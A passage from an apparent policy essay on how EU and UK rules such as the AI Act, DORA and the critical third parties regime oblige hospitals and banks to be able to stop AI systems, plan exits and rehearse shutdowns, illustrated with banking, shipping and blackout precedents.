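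Article 14 concerns the state of the AI system, which may differ from the state of the service that relies on it. A triage program that saves its records and shuts down properly has come to a halt in a safe state, even if the emergency department then has nobody who can rank 40 waiting patients. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, and ordinary surgery scheduling may not count as high-risk.

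Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people, and makes no exception if suspending it would do more harm. Together, the two articles require a hospital to be able to stop its AI, and sometimes to stop it, but they don't require the hospital to be able to manage without it. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires hospitals and energy companies to plan for continuity, but mainly during cyber incidents.

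### Exit plans in finance

Banks have much stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory obligations or harming its service to customers. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it regularly.

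The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves away from it. This is a phase-out agreed in advance, but it would offer little protection if a government had ordered the supplier to stop or if the service had become dangerous.

DORA also has the clearest requirement to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause. If a critical supplier fails to deal with a risk, financial regulators can, as a last resort, make firms suspend their use of its services or end their contracts with it. Regulators must first consider whether this would threaten the continuity of the firms' business, and they must give firms time to carry out their exit plans. A law on AI in hospitals could use almost the same wording, replacing customers with patients and adding a faster procedure for urgent dangers.

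DORA affects AI developers mostly through their customers. A bank that relies on Claude or ChatGPT for a critical function needs a way to stop using it, even if the supplier is small. European authorities directly supervise only the suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

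Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A supplier designated by the Treasury must map what its services depend on, test how it would handle severe disruption, and prepare for an orderly end to each important service. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. On that record, neither regime directly supervises a company whose main business is building AI models.

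A bank cannot check for itself whether two suppliers share a fault. DORA requires banks to consider how far they depend on a few suppliers, but only a supervisor with access to both companies could find out whether the replacement named in an exit plan uses the same model as the current supplier.

### Whether anyone would use the plan

The main doubt about all these duties is that people may not use a plan that exists only on paper, just as the Swiss authorities did not use theirs for Credit Suisse. DORA requires sufficient testing, but a bank might satisfy that requirement with a meeting in which managers talk through the steps and no one switches anything off.

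A shutdown is easier to rehearse for an AI system than for a bank. Nobody can put a healthy bank through resolution for practice, but a hospital can rehearse the real procedure by turning its scheduler off for a week and then back on. The board would learn how many operations the planners can arrange instead of trusting an estimate. That removes one good reason to hesitate, though patients and surgeons who would lose by a stop would still object.

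Publishing the results can pressure a reluctant organisation to prepare. In April 2016, American regulators announced that the resolution plans of five of the country's eight largest banks were not credible. Four had fixed the problems by December. Wells Fargo had not, so regulators barred it from certain kinds of expansion until it did. This is good evidence that publicity backed by penalties improves plans, but not that anyone would carry them out.

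Published results can also falsely reassure people. In July 2010, European regulators reported that Ireland's two largest banks had passed a stress test, but by the end of November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A hospital drill held in a quiet week in August would mislead the public in the same way. In cyber defence, publishing the results would show attackers where the fallback was weakest, so they should probably go only to a regulator.

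The third remedy is to name one person who decides. After the tanker *Sea Empress* spilled about 72,000 tonnes of oil off Wales in 1996, a review by the judge Lord Donaldson led Britain to appoint a single official who can take control of a stricken ship without waiting for ministers. In January 2007 that official, Robin Middleton, had the damaged container ship *MSC Napoli* run aground off the Devon village of Branscombe because it might otherwise have broken up at sea. Oil and containers washed ashore, but Middleton had accepted definite harm to one place to avoid a possible disaster along a much longer coast. A board of interested parties tends to put off that kind of choice.

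Someone with the authority to order a shutdown may still not do it if they fear the consequences. During the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, cutting off some 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped the failure from spreading. The operators had the authority to do this but did not, partly because their alarm software had failed and they didn't understand how bad things were. But the official investigation also recommended shielding operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

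A hospital could go further and make shutdown the default once evidence of a fault passed a level agreed in advance. The named official would then have to stop the scheduler or sign a public explanation of why it was still running. If the hospital's planners had failed their last drill, the official might write that stopping would do more harm, and the regulator would learn that the fallback was inadequate while there was still time to fix it.

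These rules do not bind foreign governments. A hospital in Lyon could name its official, rehearse a shutdown every quarter and publish the results, and still lose its model in an evening if the US government ordered it shut off. The hospital's official would have no say, and the hospital would have only the fallback it had already built.
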